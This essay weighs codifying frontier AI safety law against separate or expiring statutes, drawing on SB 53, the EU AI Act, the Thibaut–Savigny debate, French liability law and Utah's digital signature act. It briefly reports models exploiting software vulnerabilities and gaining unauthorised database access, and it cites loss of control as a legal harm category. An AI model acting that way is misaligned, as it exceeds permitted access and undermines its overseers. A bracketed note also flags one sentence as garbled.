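# Whether frontier AI safety law should be codified: coherence, obsolete definitions and laws that expire

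## Codes, separate statutes and frontier AI models

Frontier AI safety law is the law on severe risks from the most capable general-purpose AI models. A legislature must first decide which models the law covers, and a definition that is right today may be wrong in two years. Most legislators so far have set the threshold at a fixed amount of computation used in training. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training computation of frontier systems has doubled about every six months, and at that rate the largest training runs grow sixteenfold in two years. By then, a model that only a handful of companies could build when the bill was being considered may be commonplace. A cheaper model, trained more efficiently and well below the threshold, may be just as dangerous.

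Legislators could gather frontier AI safety law into a single systematic code, so that its parts at least fit together, or they could pass separate statutes that are easy to change or that expire automatically. European lawyers argued over codification in the early nineteenth century, and much of what they said also applies to frontier AI.

### Codes, comprehensive statutes and piecemeal legislation

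In the technical sense, a code is a single systematic enactment meant to cover a whole field of law with a shared vocabulary and structure. Schmidt (2012), in *Codification*, an encyclopedia entry on European private law, traces this sense to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted a code so complete that no rule outside it would count as law. The Prussian code of 1794 ran to nearly 20,000 sections and still fell short of that completeness. In Schmidt's account, the part of the ideal that survives is the systematic structure, which shows how the areas of a field connect and so helps a judge reach a consistent answer in a case that no section mentions.

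Americans use the word "code" more loosely. California's legislature put its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, into the state's Business and Professions Code, according to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). That code is a standing compilation that legislators add to and cut from bill by bill, so a new chapter in it is a separate statute like any other.

A comprehensive statute is a single act covering many uses and risks of a technology. It resembles a code but leaves other law in the field in force. Piecemeal legislation consists of separate statutes, each aimed at one problem, which legislatures pass at different times or in different places. Schmidt says piecemeal legislation is popular because technical and social change keeps producing new problems, and a short statute lets a legislature respond quickly to one of them.

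No major jurisdiction has a full code of frontier AI law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls it probably the most comprehensive AI law in the world. The first regulation to amend it, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), describes its rules as "horizontal", meaning that they apply across sectors. But under the act's ninth recital, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, the rules do not affect existing Union law, including data protection law. The act is therefore a comprehensive statute rather than a full code, and a company that complies with it must still check other European statutes.

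The law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) groups that act, in force since 22 January 2026, with the European act as a comprehensive regime. China's authorities had issued many policy documents since 2017 but no law aimed directly at AI, according to Mulrenan's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* (2026). The United States is the clearest piecemeal case, with individual states passing their own laws, often several each. Besides SB 53, California has separate statutes on documenting training data, on tools for detecting AI-generated content and on labelling such content on large platforms. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* lists all three as examples of the state's piecemeal approach.

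### What counts as a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Beyond that, definitions differ, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) concludes that there is no agreed one. Many define a frontier model by comparison with other models. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, adopted at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, cover models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives a more exact definition, which includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests.

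California's SB 53 uses a fixed compute threshold to define a frontier model. The term covers any foundation model (one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. These operations are usually counted in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the threshold applies to the total, not the number per second. Such a threshold is attractive mostly for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, notes that developers can estimate the figure before training starts and that the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. The report also finds that training compute is a weak predictor of risk and recommends using it, if at all, as an easy first filter.

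These laws target a few extreme harms. SB 53 concerns a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

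Those harms depend on what a model can do, not on how it compares with other models. A model that could help build a weapon in January can still do so in December, after five better models have come out, but a relative definition will eventually exclude it. A fixed compute threshold would still cover it, but would also cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper, and would miss any that reach the same ability with less training. California's legislators recognized part of this problem, writing in the act's findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation might then be needed. They also ordered an annual review meant to keep the definition at the frontier, so someone will have to notice when less advanced models become dangerous too.

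### The case for a code and the case against

The first argument for codification is that a single law can define "model", "developer" and "incident" once, so a company need not work out whether the next statute uses the words differently. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organisation that favours light regulation, gives an example from outside frontier safety. In 2025, it says, a firm selling hiring software in New York City, Colorado and California had to follow three sets of definitions, audit procedures and disclosure duties. State lawmakers introduced some 600 AI bills in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025), an editorial against leaving AI regulation to the 50 state legislatures. The Center puts the count for the 2025 sessions above 1,100.

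Most bills never become law, so those counts are a better measure of legislative interest than of burden. The Center also cites an estimate that differing state privacy laws would cost businesses over a trillion dollars in a decade. But privacy law applies to almost any firm with customers, while SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers in several states. I think compliance with frontier safety law is therefore less of a problem for small firms than advocates of the compliance argument suggest. Conflicting definitions could do more harm by leaving a model or an incident outside both of two statutes.

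[Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "For frontier safety in particular, compliance cost is a weaker argument than it is for small firms; what conflicting definitions could really damage is the law's reach, if a model or an incident fell between two statutes."]

Codifiers also promise equal treatment. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) objects that a statute written for one technology regulates one way of doing something and leaves nearly identical conduct unregulated. But it recommends relying on general law, such as the common law that courts develop case by case, and passing fewer technology-specific statutes of any kind. A code of frontier AI law would itself be specific to one technology. If its drafters defined the field by training computation, the code could still cover one model and exclude another that is equally dangerous.

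One worry about codification is that drafters will lock in definitions before anyone understands the concepts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* found the AI Act's language already dated in February 2025, six months after the act entered into force, partly because its frontier provisions apply to "models" and not to "systems". Amending a large act is also difficult, because each reopening gives lobby groups another chance to disrupt it. Schmidt observes that parliaments lack the expertise for systematic drafting, and that lobby groups can upset the balance of a promising draft or stop it altogether.

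The European record so far is mixed. The AI Act's definition of "safety component" helps decide which AI systems count as high-risk, but providers could not tell from the original wording whether their systems qualified. Lawmakers rewrote it within two years, in July 2026. Defenders of codes also cite the long lives of the French, Austrian and German civil codes as evidence that codification need not freeze the law. Yet even Schmidt, who is sympathetic to codes, thinks it is often better to cover new and unexplored areas in special statutes first and bring them into a code later.

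### The problem of timing

It is hard to decide how much later codification should come. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what scholars now call the dilemma of control. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his statement that early on, when society can still control a technology, too little is known about its harms to justify doing so, and that once the harms are apparent, control has become costly and slow. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes his shorter version, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

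Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for AI in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment. Acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, and acting late may leave society exposed to serious harm. This clearly resembles Collingridge's dilemma, but he worried that the technology would become entrenched, while they also worry that the law will. The difference matters for codification because the case for waiting would be much weaker if legislators could easily undo an early mistake.

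SB 53 is an attempt to act early and learn at the same time. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks, and frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, which should give later lawmakers evidence to use. The International Center for Law & Economics instead sees uncertainty as a reason to wait. It argues that waiting has an "option value" because regulators can write a better rule once the evidence is in. Its model is a 2004 US law on commercial spaceflight, which barred regulators from imposing safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, but required operators to disclose their safety records and obtain passengers' informed consent.

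The comparison with space tourism is limited because space tourists had agreed to the risk, while the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not have. Waiting is low-risk only if society can absorb the harm that occurs in the meantime. Some of the evidence is already available, since Singer, Ziosi and colleagues report that models have found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

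Collingridge's dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the good safety records of civil aviation and nuclear power, despite poor early knowledge, to a small number of competent operators and several layers of engineered protection. It argues that control has been harder where capabilities are diffuse and weakly defined. Frontier AI has features of both, because few companies train the largest models but nobody can list in advance what those models will be able to do. For such cases, Collingridge advised keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can later correct.

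### Four separate choices

Whether a law can be corrected depends on more than whether it is a code. Arguments about codification tend to conflate four choices that a legislature can make separately: how broad the law is, where its definitions are placed, who may change them, and whether the law expires. Each case below, from the civil codes to the current bills in the US Congress, needs to be assessed on all four.

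People who argue for or against a code are usually arguing about breadth, the number of uses and risks that one enactment covers. Breadth does little to settle where definitions should go, because a broad act can state a category in general terms and leave the numbers to a regulation or decree. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends roughly this approach. The statute would set the outer boundary in technology-neutral terms, describing what a system does rather than how it works, and secondary instruments would hold the detailed classifications. In South Korea, the science ministry writes the decrees that contain the technical details of compliance.

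A legislature may keep the power to change a definition or delegate it to another body. The scope of a delegated power also matters, since an official who may raise a threshold but not change what it measures cannot fix the definition if that metric stops being useful. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* therefore urges lawmakers to provide for changing the metric as well as the value.

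Under a sunset clause, a law or part of it lapses on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause only requires someone to reassess the law by a certain date, and the law stays in force whatever the result. The International Center for Law & Economics wants future AI rules to include both. It also wants Congress to preempt, or displace, state laws on the development of AI models. These proposals are compatible, because a single national statute could carry an end date.

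The EU's AI Act is much broader than California's law, but its compute threshold is easier to change. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities above 10²⁵ FLOP. Under article 51, which the data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, the European Commission can amend that threshold and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act, without a new statute. In California, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, recommending whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The legislature would have to pass another bill to change the threshold.

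## The German and French civil codes

In 1814, within months of Napoleon's defeat, two German law professors argued in print over whether Germany should have a single civil code. Anton Friedrich Justus Thibaut, of Heidelberg, wanted one within a few years. Friedrich Carl von Savigny, of Berlin, replied that nobody in Germany was yet able to write one. France had enacted its code in 1804, but Germany's did not come into force until 1900, so the two countries offer a rough comparison between codifying early and waiting.

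### Thibaut's case for a single code

German private law at the time was a patchwork. As Klippel (1999) explains in *Legal Reforms*, a lawyer might have to consult dozens of sources, depending on the territory, the town or even the village. Roman law applied where imperial and princely statutes, town laws, medieval law books and custom did not settle the matter. The more specific source was supposed to prevail, but a village custom was hard to prove, and judges who had learned Roman law at university tended to apply it instead.

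Thibaut argued in *Über die Notwendigkeit eines allgemeinen bürgerlichen Rechts für Deutschland* (1814) that legislation should be clear and exhaustive, and should suit the people living under it. He thought no German territory's law met either requirement even halfway. He considered Roman law, the fallback where local law had no rule, the worst part, because Germans did not possess an authentic text of it. In one standard edition, the variant readings took up a quarter as much space as the text. He wrote that scholars might clear up the obscurities in a thousand years, but citizens needed law that ordinary judges and advocates could remember.

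He also wanted the same law everywhere. Differences between the territories' rules caused a conflict of laws whenever people traded or moved between them, and unscrupulous lawyers profited from outsiders who did not know the local rules. He estimated that an assembly with members from every territory could finish a code of private law, criminal law and procedure in two to four years, since much of the work had already been done for the Prussian, Austrian and French codes. He put the cost to each territory at about the upkeep of a few famous actors.

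Thibaut wanted to prevent any single government from changing this code, and he hoped it would last forever. According to *Thibaut und Savigny* (Stern, 1914), a centenary edition of the texts, he even wanted the great powers allied against Napoleon to guarantee it, and several reviewers criticized him for this. This arrangement would have stopped a prince from spoiling the shared code with local exceptions, but also from repairing a bad rule until all the others agreed.

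### Savigny's reply

Savigny's answer, *Vom Beruf unsrer Zeit für Gesetzgebung und Rechtswissenschaft* ("On the vocation of our age for legislation and jurisprudence"), begins with the origin of law. Most German jurists, he wrote, believed that law normally consists of commands from the supreme power in the state. On that view, tomorrow's law need not resemble today's, and a country needs a complete code above all. Savigny thought this was historically false. He argued that law, like language, develops among a people without anyone deciding on it, and never stops changing. As society becomes more complicated, trained jurists take over developing the law on the people's behalf. In his account, law comes first from custom and later from legal scholarship, and a legislator's will plays little part.

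A good code therefore mostly records existing law, so its drafters must know that law thoroughly. They cannot list every future case, but they can find the leading principles of each field, from which a judge can work out the answer to an unlisted case. Savigny compared these principles to two sides of a triangle and the angle between them, which determine the rest of the triangle. To find the principles, drafters need a historical sense of what is peculiar to each period and legal form, and a systematic sense of how each rule bears on all the others.

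German jurists of the previous century had rarely had both. Savigny challenged anyone who doubted this to name one treatise on the Roman-German law then in use that was excellent as a book, not merely useful for some purpose. If able and hard-working scholars had not managed to write one, he argued, they could not write a good code either, because that was the same task but harder. He added that the German language was not yet fit for legislation.

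The paradox comes from applying these conditions to history, where the only age able to write a code has no need of one. Young peoples know their own law vividly but lack the language and logic to set it down, and declining ages lack nearly everything the task requires. That leaves a middle period, when legal learning is at its height. Such an age could only write a code for worse times to come, and few generations take that trouble.

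Savigny also thought that a bad code would do harm. In the chapter that Stern calls the centre of the pamphlet, he warned that it was dangerous for public authority to fix a state of very deficient knowledge in place. His example was the edict of the Ostrogothic king Theoderic, from around the year 500, whose drafters restated Roman material that they could not master. Those drafters had nothing to spoil, but in 1814 German legal science was reviving, and nobody could know "how much better" a future Savigny's contemporaries would forfeit by making their present defects permanent. *A Call for Scientific Purity*, a chapter on the history of legal method, reports his view that a code would not remove the older law, because custom, case law and doctrine would continue to operate beside the statute whatever the legislator abolished.

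His remedy was to improve the lawyers by teaching them a common legal science at the universities, which would in time give Germans a common law. Until then, he thought legislators should only settle disputed points and record old customs. He also objected on practical grounds that Thibaut's code would unify only half of Germany and cut the other half off more sharply than before.

Savigny's warning that a code can lock in deficient knowledge is the strongest part of his argument, and it does not depend on his theory of national growth. The paradox is weaker because its second half assumes that a country needs a code only to make up for poor lawyers. Thibaut's complaint was about conflicting laws, and even perfectly learned courts in Saxony and Hanover would have given different answers where their statutes differed. Stern similarly argues that Savigny missed the practical value of uniform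 law and measured every proposal against an ideal code that no one could write.

Savigny's criticism of the French code is harder to reconcile with the code's later history. He said that four drafters had finished the basic text in a few months and made elementary mistakes about Roman law. He also said that France's Council of State, debating the draft article by article, had spent at least four times as long on when a seller may undo a sale as on the first two chapters of contract law. These criticisms may be fair, but Legrand points out in *Strange Power of Words* (1994) that France kept the code for nearly two hundred years while going through fifteen constitutions.

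Savigny partly changed his mind. In the preface to his second edition of 1828, translated in *De la vocación de nuestra época para la legislación y la ciencia del Derecho* (2015), he withdrew his verdict on French jurists, calling it one-sided, and praised their practical writing as better than anything in Germany. But he insisted that French practice was good in spite of the code. Even on that view, good lawyers had done good work under a mediocre code, a milder outcome than the permanent damage he had predicted.

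### What Germany gained and lost by waiting

Savigny probably did not hold up German codification, though he is often said to have delayed it for most of a century. Stern thinks Savigny's pamphlet had no influence on the failure of Thibaut's plan, and quotes him in 1816 saying that nobody could seriously claim a general code would otherwise have come about. The German Confederation of 1815 had no parliament that could have enacted one. A constitutional amendment gave the new empire power over the whole of civil law only in December 1873, two years after unification.

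Drafting began the next year. A commission dominated by judges and professors worked until 1887 and published its draft in 1888, which was heavily criticized. The legal historian Otto von Gierke found it too Roman and too abstract, and the Austrian jurist Anton Menger wrote that it neglected people without property. A second commission, which included some non-lawyers, began revising the draft in 1890. Parliament passed the code in the summer of 1896, and the emperor promulgated it on 18 August. It took effect on 1 January 1900, giving the public more than three years to prepare. Thibaut had estimated that a code would take two to four years, but this one took twenty-two from the start of drafting to enactment, even with a national legislature and two more generations of scholarship to draw on.

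That scholarship was the main gain from the delay. Zimmermann's *Codification* (2012) describes how Savigny set out in his later eight-volume *System* to supply the ordered principles he had found missing in 1814. His successors extended the work, and the code incorporated it. Bernhard Windscheid, one of Savigny's most faithful disciples, helped to draft the code, and in 1878 he wrote that nearly all German lawyers had yearned for it. By then the drafters were confident enough to deliberately leave many questions for courts and scholars to answer from the code's principles.

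Stern and Zimmermann draw different lessons from the 1900 code because they interpret Savigny differently. Stern sees him as an opponent of codes in general, since Savigny warmly praised a reviewer who had summarised him that way and never corrected the summary. On this reading, the code's success refutes him. Zimmermann takes him to have said only that it was too early for a code, which makes the 1900 code look more like a result of his own programme. Savigny's text supports both readings. He wrote that once legal science had matured there would be time to consider whether codes were the best form, but added that he did not promise such a time would ever come.

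The wait for a code mainly hurt people who had to use the law in the meantime. Many German states tried to draft civil codes after 1815, but only Saxony put one into force, in 1865. Elsewhere, unless an older code applied, Roman law and local statutes continued until 1900, according to Klippel. All of Thibaut's complaints about uncertainty and conflicting laws therefore held for another three generations. The Rhineland and Baden were exceptions because they used versions of the French code for almost the whole century. Their lawyers were attached to it and resisted attempts to replace it, so an imported code from 1804 was evidently workable in Germany.

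Klippel argues that textbooks overlook how much the German states legislated in the meantime, between 1815 and 1871. They passed criminal codes, procedural codes, industrial codes and trade laws, and he thinks these did much to adapt the law to a changing economy. The states also unified commercial law before Germany became one nation. From 1861 most of them separately enacted a common commercial code drafted by a joint commission, a method American states later used for their uniform commercial law. Businesses thus had much of the uniformity they needed most urgently, decades before anyone had settled the general theory of property and obligations.

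A less obvious drawback of the long preparation was that it gave the drafters a better grasp of old problems but not of new ones. Scholars had spent the century perfecting concepts from Roman sources while Germany industrialised, and the finished code offered factory workers little. The jurist Gustav Radbruch later judged that it belonged more to the end of the nineteenth century than to the beginning of the twentieth.

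In *Dystopian or Not*, Puder (2024) considers two alternative histories, one in which Germany adopted a civil code much earlier and one in which it never adopted one. An earlier code would very likely have followed the French model and been technically cruder than the code of 1900. Whether Germans would have been worse off depends on how well courts can adapt a crude code, which has to be judged from France's experience.

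### How old words came to cover motor cars

The French drafters did not try to foresee everything. Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, the most prominent of them, thought legislation should lay down principles "fertile in consequences" and leave the detail to judges. Article 4 of the code required judges to decide cases even when the law was silent or obscure, and made any judge who refused on that ground guilty of denying justice.

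The Prussian code took the opposite approach and aged much faster. Its drafters hoped the text would be so clear that it needed no interpretation. Klippel calls this an illusion and cites the legal journals that appeared to keep Prussian lawyers informed of amendments, doubtful points and new cases. One of them published 66 volumes between 1813 and 1845.

The best-known example of French adaptation concerns the first paragraph of article 1384, which made a person liable for damage caused by his own acts, by people for whom he was responsible, or by things in his keeping. In 1804 the phrase about things was probably only an introduction to the articles that followed, on animals and collapsing buildings. For most of the nineteenth century courts gave it no independent force, so anyone injured by some other object had to prove that its owner was at fault.

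Industrial machinery made that burden unfair, because a worker injured by an exploding boiler often could not show what had gone wrong. In 1896 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, held the owner of a steam tug liable under article 1384 after an explosion killed a mechanic, although the owner was not to blame for the defect that caused it. The introductory phrase had become a rule of its own. Lower courts then disagreed about how far the rule went. Cars were particularly difficult because a driver controls them, so it was unclear whether the damage was done by the thing or by the driver.

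In April 1925 a company's lorry knocked down and badly injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur in Belfort. The court of appeal at Besançon refused to apply article 1384, reasoning that a lorry in a driver's hands was not the cause of the accident unless it had a defect. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 1927 and sent the case to the court at Lyon, which also refused. All the chambers of the Cour de cassation then sat together and settled the point on 13 February 1930. They held that article 1384 did not distinguish between things operated by a human hand and other things. The thing did not need to have a defect, because liability attached to keeping it. A keeper could escape liability only by proving an external cause, such as an unforeseeable event beyond his control. Proof that he had not been careless was no longer enough.

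The courts built a system of strict liability on a sentence that Parliament had not changed. Its drafters had never seen an engine, but they had worded it generally enough to cover one. This is the best evidence that a code does not have to stop the law from developing. Zimmermann finds the same pattern across Europe. He writes that civil codes held back neither the law nor legal scholarship, because they came out of a tradition that courts and scholars had made and carried on. Windscheid had already made a similar point when he called a code a mere ripple in the stream.

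Still, the French solution was slow, as cars had been on French roads for more than thirty years by 1930. German legislators, whose code contained no such general phrase, passed a separate statute in 1909 that made the keeper of a motor vehicle liable without proof of fault, with a cap on damages. They defined a motor vehicle as one that was driven by an engine and did not run on rails, and that definition has survived in substance. The narrow statute addressed this problem twenty-one years before the general words did, and it gave owners and insurers notice before the accidents happened.

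The French solution also had a flaw that the courts could not fully fix. Insurers kept arguing that victims were partly to blame, and a pedestrian who had stepped out carelessly could receive less compensation. In 1982 the Cour de cassation abruptly held that a victim's fault would no longer reduce the award unless it amounted to an event that the keeper could neither foresee nor resist. Many lawyers took this as a challenge to parliament, which responded with a statute of 5 July 1985. Under that law, injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers are compensated for bodily harm unless their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Children under 16 and people over 70 are compensated even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury. Drawing such distinctions, with exact ages, is a job for a legislature, and parliament put them in a separate statute outside the civil code.

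### General clauses

A "general clause" is a broadly worded standard, such as reasonable care or good faith, whose content courts fill in case by case. It works rather like a power delegated to judges, except that they can use it only when somebody sues. A famous example is section 242 of the German code, which says debtors must perform as good faith requires.

The hardest test of section 242, the code's good-faith provision, came with the inflation of the early 1920s. Debtors were paying off pre-war mortgages in worthless paper marks, and German law treated one mark as equal to any other. In November 1923 the Reichsgericht, then the supreme court, held that good faith could entitle the creditor to a higher sum. The legislators who voted for the code in 1896 had not imagined such an inflation, and no rule about currency could have dealt with it as well as the general duty of good faith. But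 savers had already lost fortunes by the time of the ruling, and general rates for revaluing debts had to be set by legislation in 1924 and 1925.

The same openness lets judges misuse a general clause. After 1933, German judges used good faith and similar standards to bring National Socialist doctrine into private law without waiting for new statutes, as the legal scholar Bernd Rüthers documented in 1968. General clauses make a code durable by moving decisions from the legislature to the courts, so how well they work depends on the courts.

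### Decodification

The 1985 traffic statute is one of thousands that European legislatures have placed outside their civil codes. The Italian jurist Natalino Irti called this development decodification in *L'età della decodificazione* ("The age of decodification"), first published in 1979. He argued that special statutes at first only carried out the code's principles or made exceptions to them. Later statutes had aims of their own, in areas such as tenancy and employment, and courts began to interpret them in light of one another. They became small systems with their own principles. Judges would look to these statutes first and turn to the code only for matters they did not cover, so the general law became residual law. The code could lose its content while remaining formally in force.

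Zimmermann accepts the description more readily than the diagnosis. He observes that the German code was never complete. Its drafters left out existing statutes on railway accidents (1871) and instalment sales (1894), and close to a hundred articles of the introductory act reserved matters for the individual states. He also doubts that special statutes follow a different logic from codes. Consumer protection statutes protect people from contracts they did not freely choose, as do the civil codes' own old rules on usury. If that is right, legislators can bring special law back into the code. Germany did so with several consumer statutes in 2002, which required one of the largest revisions in the code's history.

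If Irti is right, a legislature that codifies a fast-moving subject will have to keep updating the code. Legislators will be tempted to answer each new problem by passing a short separate act with its own definitions. Unless someone regularly incorporates those acts into the code, the law will end up split between the code and a patchwork of separate acts.

### Compiling without changing the substance

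Since 1989 France has pursued a more modest kind of codification. A government commission set up that September gathers the statutes in force on a subject, arranges them logically, renumbers them and repeals the scattered originals. Lawyers call this codification *à droit constant*, or "with the law unchanged". A statute of April 2000 allows only the changes needed to make the text coherent, respect higher-ranking law and harmonise the law. Because the method supposedly changes nothing of substance, parliament could authorise the government to enact nine such codes by ordinance. The Constitutional Council approved this in December 1999, reasoning that citizens need law they can find and understand, and that parliament's crowded timetable was delaying the codes.

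Several of the usual objections to codes are weak against this method. Savigny feared that drafters would give lasting authority to ideas they had not mastered, but these compilers add no ideas. Renumbering a premature rule doesn't make it more premature, and parliament can still amend it without changing the rest of the code. Lobby groups have less to fight over because the compilers don't reopen the bargains behind each statute. The method can also limit decodification, since legislators can write later statutes as amendments to the compiled code, where readers will find them. It is close to the kind of legislation Savigny himself would allow, which settled disputed points and recorded existing law.

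A compilation that leaves the substance of the law alone cannot deliver what Thibaut wanted, because if two statutes define the same word differently, the compilers have to print both definitions. Zimmermann dismisses the French consumer code of 1993 as a mere compilation, neither comprehensive nor systematic. Legrand, reviewing a study by the Hungarian legal theorist Csaba Varga, agrees that codification is a neutral form and that codifying bad law does not improve it. Leaving the substance unchanged is also difficult. When the government recast the labour code in 2007, critics objected that splitting an article or moving it to another chapter can alter how courts read it.

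The attraction for frontier AI would be that a legislature could start with separate statutes and compile them once there were enough to justify it. Legislators could then see conflicting definitions of a model or an incident side by side, but they would still have to vote on the substance to remove the conflict.

### How far private law is a guide

The civil codes mostly consolidated existing rules, which a code of frontier AI law could not do today. Zimmermann likens them to restatements of what Windscheid called the legal achievements of centuries, and stresses how much of their content came from Roman law. Sale, loan and damage to property had produced disputes since antiquity, so a drafter in 1804 could choose among solutions that courts had tried many times. Savigny thought even this inherited law was too poorly understood to codify. By his standard, frontier AI law, with a handful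 of statutes and almost no decided cases, is nowhere near ready. Even a much more lenient standard would give reason to hesitate over codifying its central definitions.

General wording worked in France because of the kind of harm involved as well as the drafting. Road accidents are frequent, each does limited harm, and insurers can price the risk. Courts could therefore use what they learned from one collision to decide the next, and the five years between Lise Jand'heur's injury and the ruling did not put the country at risk. The harms that frontier AI laws address may be rare and very large, so hundreds of people may have died before a court hears its first case. The developer responsible might also be unable to pay compensation.

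General clauses would have another limitation even if AI harms were small. Courts use them to judge conduct afterwards, but much of frontier safety law consists of duties that apply beforehand, such as publishing a safety framework. A company has to know before it releases a model whether those duties apply to it, and a standard like "reasonable care" is too vague to settle that. A precise definition is therefore hard to avoid, and such definitions are the part of a law that new technology is most likely to make obsolete.

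## Early American laws on digital signatures and software licences

The Utah Digital Signature Act of 1995 was the first American statute of its kind. It set out in detail how people could sign contracts over the internet, and it included a precise technical definition for a technology that hardly anyone was using yet. In 1999 a national drafting body completed an even longer statute on software licences. Utah repealed its act after eleven years and, for rather different reasons, only two states ever adopted the software statute.

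### The technique behind the Utah act

A digital signature in this sense relies on public-key cryptography, not a scanned image of a handwritten name. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described this kind of cryptography in 1976. Each user has two mathematically linked keys, and publishes one while keeping the other secret. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

*Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle 1996) explains digital signatures using two correspondents, Alice and Bob. Alice's software runs her document through a hash function, which condenses a text of any length into a short string that is, for practical purposes, unique to it. The software encrypts that string with her private key and attaches the result to the document. Bob's software decrypts the string with Alice's public key, computes the hash of the document he received, and compares the two. If they match,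 someone holding Alice's private key signed the document and nobody has altered it since.

Bob still cannot tell whether the key belongs to Alice, because an impostor could publish a key under her name. A certification authority, which is a trusted third party, therefore checks Alice's identity and issues a certificate linking her to her public key. If someone steals her private key, the authority revokes the certificate and adds it to a public list, which Bob should check before he relies on the signature.

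Utah's act set up a licensing system for these authorities, headed by a division of the state's commerce department. Authorities could operate without a licence, but the act's favourable presumptions in court covered only signatures backed by a licensed one. To get a licence, an authority had to post a bond or letter of credit and use secure computer systems, and it then had to pass an annual audit. One of the act's stated purposes was to give legal effect to X.509, a technical standard for certificate formats. Engineers had designed X.509 with telephone directories in mind, and had to revise it within a few years because it was too limited for other networks.

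The legislature repealed and re-enacted large parts of the act in 1996. The original had restricted licences to Utah lawyers, financial institutions, title and escrow companies and certain public bodies, and the new version dropped that restriction. By then more than ten other states were preparing digital signature laws, and many looked to Utah's as a model. At least one proposal followed the 1995 text that Utah had just replaced.

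The division could set the size of the bond and the form of certificates by rule. It could not replace public-key cryptography with another technique, because the legislature had written public-key cryptography into the act's definitions. Biddle objected mainly to how the act assigned liability. A user careless with a private key faced potentially unlimited losses, while the act in effect capped what a certification authority would have to pay. American credit card holders, by comparison, were liable for at most 50 dollars of unauthorised charges.

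### Why the market did not appear

The drafters expected strangers to make contracts online, each relying on a certificate that a third party had issued to the other. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, found that the number of such contracts was negligible by early 2001, and possibly zero. Electricity companies did use certificates to reserve transmission capacity, but in a closed system that federal regulators had ordered them to use.

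Online trade was growing quickly all the same. Shoppers paid by credit card, and sellers checked billing addresses and ran fraud-detection software. Companies that traded regularly agreed in advance how to identify themselves and who would bear the loss if something went wrong. They had little legal reason to want more, since many agreements are binding without a signature, and a rubber stamp can count as a signature.

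A digital signature also showed only that somebody had used Alice's private key, not that Alice had used it or had meant to be bound. If the key was on her office computer and her password was taped to the monitor, any colleague could have signed for her. No one had yet found a profitable way to guarantee the contents of certificates, either.

Yet the cryptography succeeded in a different use from the one Utah's legislators had chosen. Web browsers used it in Secure Sockets Layer, the system behind the padlock icon, to check that a site was genuine and to encrypt what customers sent. Winn cites a trade report that VeriSign, a leading supplier, had since 1998 installed more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers, but only about 345 of the kind that identifies a user. Nobody signs anything when a browser opens a secure connection, so Utah's rules on signatures did not apply.

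The unused statute then stayed in force for years. In *Erasing the Digital Signature Law*, Windley (2005) welcomed a state senator's plan to repeal it, since nobody was using it. The governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, according to the National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* (2006). By then other laws used the act's terms, so the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20*, as introduced, had to amend twelve sections outside the act, including provisions on notaries, limited liability companies and controlled substances.

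### Laws that named no technique

Utah already had a replacement, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which it had adopted in 2000. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, now called the Uniform Law Commission, had completed the act in 1999. The Commission drafts statutes that each state may adopt or ignore. The states appoint its members, more than 500 lawyers (Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau, 2024), who work without a salary.

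UETA's central rule is that a court may not deny effect to a record or signature solely because it is electronic. Any electronic sound, symbol or process counts as a signature if a person adopts it intending to sign, so a typed name or a public-key signature can be enough. The act applies only where both sides have agreed to deal electronically.

This short rule in UETA let electronic records satisfy state laws that required paper ones, without legislators having to amend each law. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston had identified more than 2,500 state laws that required people to keep their cancelled cheques, which made it hard for banks to stop moving paper cheques.

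In 2000, Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act, or E-SIGN, which applied much the same rule nationwide. Businesses had complained that state laws differed. The president of a certification company testified that the differences confused the market and would probably slow electronic commerce, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. States could depart from E-SIGN's rule by adopting UETA, or by passing a consistent law of their own that gave no particular technology a higher legal status.

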